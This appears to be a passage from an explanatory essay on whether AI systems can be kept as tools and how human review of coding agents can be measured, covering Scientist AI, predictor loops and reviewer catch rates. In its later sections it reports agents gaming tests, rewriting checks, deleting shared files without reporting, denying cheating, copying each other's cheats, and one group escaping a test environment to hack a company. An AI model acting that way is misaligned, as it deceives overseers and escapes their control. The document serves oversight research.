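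Staying able to notice problems takes deliberate practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. The shop could have each developer trace one payment fault a month without the agent, or explain a plan in their own words before approving it. Yan and Gašević cite evidence that having to justify a decision before accepting AI advice reduces overreliance, even though people find it less convenient. Either habit would use up some of the time the shop bought the agent to save, and the loss would grow as the agent got faster.

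## What this means for proposals to build AI only as a tool

Practice keeps people able to judge what an AI system gives them. Proposals to build AI only as a tool mostly rely on different safeguards, which govern how companies train a model, what they may sell, or which jobs they give it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a Scientist AI with no goals of its own. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) against building systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, describes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) a future with many specialized AI services instead of one general agent.

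| Proposal | What makes the AI a tool | Where the restriction falls |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | It predicts and explains, and prefers no outcome | The model, through its training |
| Aguirre | It lacks high autonomy, high generality or high intelligence | The product, and the computing power behind it |
| Drexler | It does one bounded task | How people divide the work among systems |

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

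*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* identifies three things a system needs to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A program trained only to estimate which label fits a photograph is not, but it would acquire a preference if its makers gave one label double weight.

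Scientist AI is a proposed system that would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities. When asked how likely something is, it would average the predictions of competing theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data.

LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, has since developed the argument further. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies on two features of the training. First, the data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the model learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them and their goals. Second, nothing in the training rewards the model for what happens after people use its predictions. The paper calls such training consequence-invariant.

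Bengio and colleagues use a simple case to address Tallinn's worry that such a system might try to make its own answers come true. In it, a number goes up or down by one at each step. The predictor announces the chance that it will go up, and the announcement makes itself true as long as it lies between 25% and 75%. A predictor that wanted the number to reach 10 could announce 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. But if *q*(*z*) is the announced chance of going up from *z*, a consequence-invariant predictor has to satisfy

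```
q(z) = 1 − q(−z)
```

If the predictor announces 75% at 5, the symmetry requires it to announce 25% at −5, which pushes the number away from 10, so it can't steer toward 10 from every starting point. It could still steer toward zero, as Bengio and colleagues point out, because changing the sign of zero leaves it unchanged. They require this symmetry only of the training, since a real predictor will always make some lopsided errors.

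Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with a filter on its answers:

```
P(dangerous) ≤ C × R
```

Before any training, predictors are grouped by how much error they make. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

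Nobody can compute either number in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because serious harm would require many false safety judgments that fit together, and training never rewards a predictor for making them. The theorem follows in a few lines once we assume a limit on *C*, so the case depends on these informal arguments. LawZero is still developing the design, and announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating its core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

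The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. A predictor that mistook equal charges within an hour of each other for duplicates could still cost the payment service its $9,000.

### The same predictor in a loop

Suppose the shop has a perfect Scientist AI, and a developer writes a short program around it:

```
every day:
    for each plan in possible_plans:
        p = predict("no double charges tomorrow", given plan)
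    execute(the plan with the highest p)
    add the new payment logs to the data
```

The predictor accurately estimates that labeling each order has a 97% chance of success and that refusing any second payment from the same customer on the same day has a 99.9% chance. The program carries out the plan more likely to succeed, so the shop turns away everyone who comes back that day to buy something else.

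The preference between the plans came from the line a person wrote to pick the highest number, not from the predictor. Someone at the shop who knew about returning customers would have had good reason to choose labels, but nobody could object before the program acted. By the criterion based on reasons, the system isn't a tool for deciding which payments to refuse, even though the predictor, its only intelligent part, has no goals.

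*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes almost exactly this loop as a way a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. Bengio and colleagues also state that their guarantee doesn't rule out using the predictor inside an agentic system, and they leave the safety of such systems for later work. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the organization's current research includes agentic extensions. LawZero is therefore trying to build a model that is safe to put inside other systems, including agents.

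This arrangement has an advantage over an ordinary agent because Bengio and colleagues require the surrounding code to choose among predictions by explicit criteria that people have audited. An auditor who reads "pick the plan most likely to end double charges" can ask what else that plan might do, whereas the goals of an agent trained by reinforcement learning may be spread through millions of numbers.

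Their design also includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much. But the designers have to specify the harm, so the guardrail would have protected the returning customers only if somebody had thought of them.

### Restricting the product or the job

Aguirre proposes that governments cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, and make developers strictly liable for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A very capable system could still be a tool if it lacked one of the three.

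Autonomy is the hardest of these for a regulator to control through the product, because users can change it by switching modes or by approving plans without reading them. Banning the sale of automatic modes wouldn't stop a developer from writing a loop like the one above. A cap on computing power is cruder, but it would still apply even if users were careless.

Drexler's proposal restricts the job each AI service does. A service would deliver a bounded result using limited time and resources, though the model behind it could be very capable. Only the whole collection of services, including those that develop new services, would be general.

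Suppose the shop's coding agent could run the entire payment system, but the shop uses it only to draft refunds. It can read charges and orders and write a list, and it has no access to the account that pays. It lists 500 refunds, of which 450 are owed. A clerk who sees each customer's orders beside the charges strikes out 45 of the 50 wrong refunds and nine of the right ones:

```
responsiveness = 45/50 − 9/450 = 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88
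```

This agent is very nearly a full tool in the decision to pay a listed refund, even if its training gave it goals. It isn't a tool in the decision about which charges to leave off the list, because the clerk never sees those. If the clerk approves the list without reading it, the judgment is left to the agent, though its narrow role limits the damage.

Giving each AI system a narrow role doesn't guarantee a role for a person. One service could diagnose a fault, another could write the plan, a third could change the code and a fourth could pay the refunds, without a person making any decision after the first request. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes how a misunderstanding can travel along such a chain. Current models generally comply with a request unless it breaks a fixed rule, so each agent may pass on a slightly wrong instruction without questioning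 it. The paper calls for agents to recognize when a request is ambiguous, then challenge it or ask a person.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also accepts that narrow agents might be safe to operate if their limited abilities made the risk small enough, but warns that such agents could collude.

### What a record of decisions can't reveal

A serious objection to judging a system by how the team divides its decisions is that a component with aims of its own can be dangerous even when a person decides. Those aims will not appear in any record of who decided.

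In a hypothetical case, two coding agents have each proposed the same 1,000 plans to the same developer, who rejected the same 50. One agent is trying to fix the payment service, while the other is trying to get its work accepted. On the next job, the fault is very hard to fix, and the second agent quietly rewrites the test so that it passes. The developer had responded to both agents in the same way, and nothing in the approval log distinguished them beforehand.

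Responsiveness is also an average over mistakes, and an agent with its own aims may make a different mix of them. Suppose the developer catches 90% of flaws confined to one file but only 5% of those spread over several. An agent that errs by accident will produce both kinds, but one that wants approval and has learned what the developer misses could produce only the second kind, and the developer would then catch only 5% of its flaws. Yudkowsky's planner, which chose its words for their effect on the reader, would exploit its user in the same way.

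Recent tests suggest that models behave very differently when they can cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

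The following rates come from Gray Swan's site and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
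| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Always cheating in a single scenario would add four percentage points to a model's score, so the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% may mean little. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to come from one scenario. Careless users can't explain it either, because all the models faced the same scenarios.

Cheating doesn't prove that an AI has a hidden aim. The agent that deleted the file may just have failed to check who was using it. But InternetUA also reports Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways, so there is reason to treat cheating as a warning sign.

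Asking an agent whether it cheated may not help. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The institute finds such cases with a separate AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions, and it treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss some. Unlike a record of who approved the work, a record of what the agent did can therefore expose cheating that the agent's own report leaves out.

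To compare the effect of the model with the effect of its reviewer, suppose two agents do 1,000 jobs each and cheat at the lowest and highest rates in the table:

| Cheating rate | Cheats that get through if the reviewer catches none | If the reviewer catches half | If the reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8 | 4 | About 1 |
| 62.8% | 628 | 314 | About 63 |

A developer who accepts everything from the model that cheats least, without reading it, would let through fewer cheats than a developer who catches nine in ten cheats from the model that cheats most. Agents may cheat less in ordinary work than in scenarios designed to test for cheating, and some cheats can do far more harm than others. Even so, a company that carefully measured how well its developers catch cheating but ignored its choice of model could easily overlook the larger risk.

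The objection is right that measuring the team can't replace testing the model. It is also the best argument for Scientist AI, whose training is meant to prevent what approval logs can't detect. But the team still has to be measured even if the model is tested, because the loop that turned away returning customers did so with a predictor that had no aims.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

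An agent's behavior can also depend on what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents shared records of each other's work.

When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any cheating to copy. That instruction may have led some to treat passing the tests as the whole job. But agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheating accepted went on to cheat.

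The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

How readily an agent copies a cheat it has seen is a property of that agent, but how many agents see the cheat depends on how somebody has connected them. If 256 agents cheat at the network rates (2% without a cheating neighbor and 44% with one), about five will cheat when they work separately. If they all read one shared record and a cheat appears in it early, about 112 of the other 255 will cheat, though this figure is rough because Vaid measured the rates in particular networks. The agents are identical in both arrangements, so the difference comes from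 how the group is connected.

Testing the agents one at a time would therefore miss most of the danger. The analysis has to include their shared record, just as an account of the cockpit had to include the speed card. This doesn't make the group itself an agent, since each member is trying to pass the check and the group needn't have any further goal.

The spread of cheating between agents also makes human review harder to measure. Vaid changed only the label on a cheat and found that most agents copied it even when the label said "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. If a developer spots an agent's rewritten test and rejects it, that decision is perfect by the criterion. But if the rejected test stays where other agents can read it, they may copy the cheat.

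### Labels, reviews and tests

When a whole product is called a tool, a buyer learns little about who will make which decisions. A more useful description would name the decision, as in "a tool for choosing how to prevent repeat charges, which sends refunds under $20 without review".

One drawback is that agents run into decisions nobody listed, as the payment agent did with refunds. The shop could require a person to approve any unlisted action that is hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose stricter limits on authority for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or making a trade, than for drafting an email. This would help, but something still has to notice that a decision is new, and often only the agent can.

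Human review should focus on the points where it changes outcomes. Plans are the most promising place for it, because they are easier to judge than single commands and people reject them much more often. However, nobody has shown that people reject the right plans.

An agent can depart from its plan, and an agent with its own aims could write a plan designed to pass review. Agents whose plans are reviewed therefore still need limits on access and automated checks while they work. Review also takes time, which competitors may not spend. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from management the idea of a "span of control", the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. If a developer can judge ten plans a day and the shop's agents produce 200, the shop should choose the ten with the most at stake and admit that nobody reviews the other 190.

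A company that relies on human review should also test whether it works by planting flaws and counting how many the reviewers catch. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a developer catches 16 of 20 flawed plans, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

People who know about the test will probably read more carefully, so the result may overstate how well they would do without it. That extra care is a good reason to keep planting flaws. A harder problem is that the test includes only flaws somebody thought of. Testers could partly address this by having a second AI model devise flaws meant to slip past the reviewer, which would give a better idea of how the developer would fare against an agent with its own aims.

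Teams made up only of AI agents need separate treatment, because responsiveness can't be measured for decisions made within a team when no person is there to reverse them. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. People outside such a team can still control what the agents can access, which of them can read each other's work, and who can stop them.

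Testing should cover the group as well as its members. Before connecting 256 agents, a company could include one agent that cheats in a closed trial and count how many others copy it, then repeat the trial with rejected work removed from the shared record. A proven guarantee for each member might not be enough. Bengio and colleagues' result applies to a single predictor, and they leave open whether it would hold for several that interact.

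A company might try to avoid these stricter tests by adding an employee who approves whatever the agents propose. If the employee approves the flawed planted plans as readily as the sound ones, the company should test the team as if the agents were working alone.
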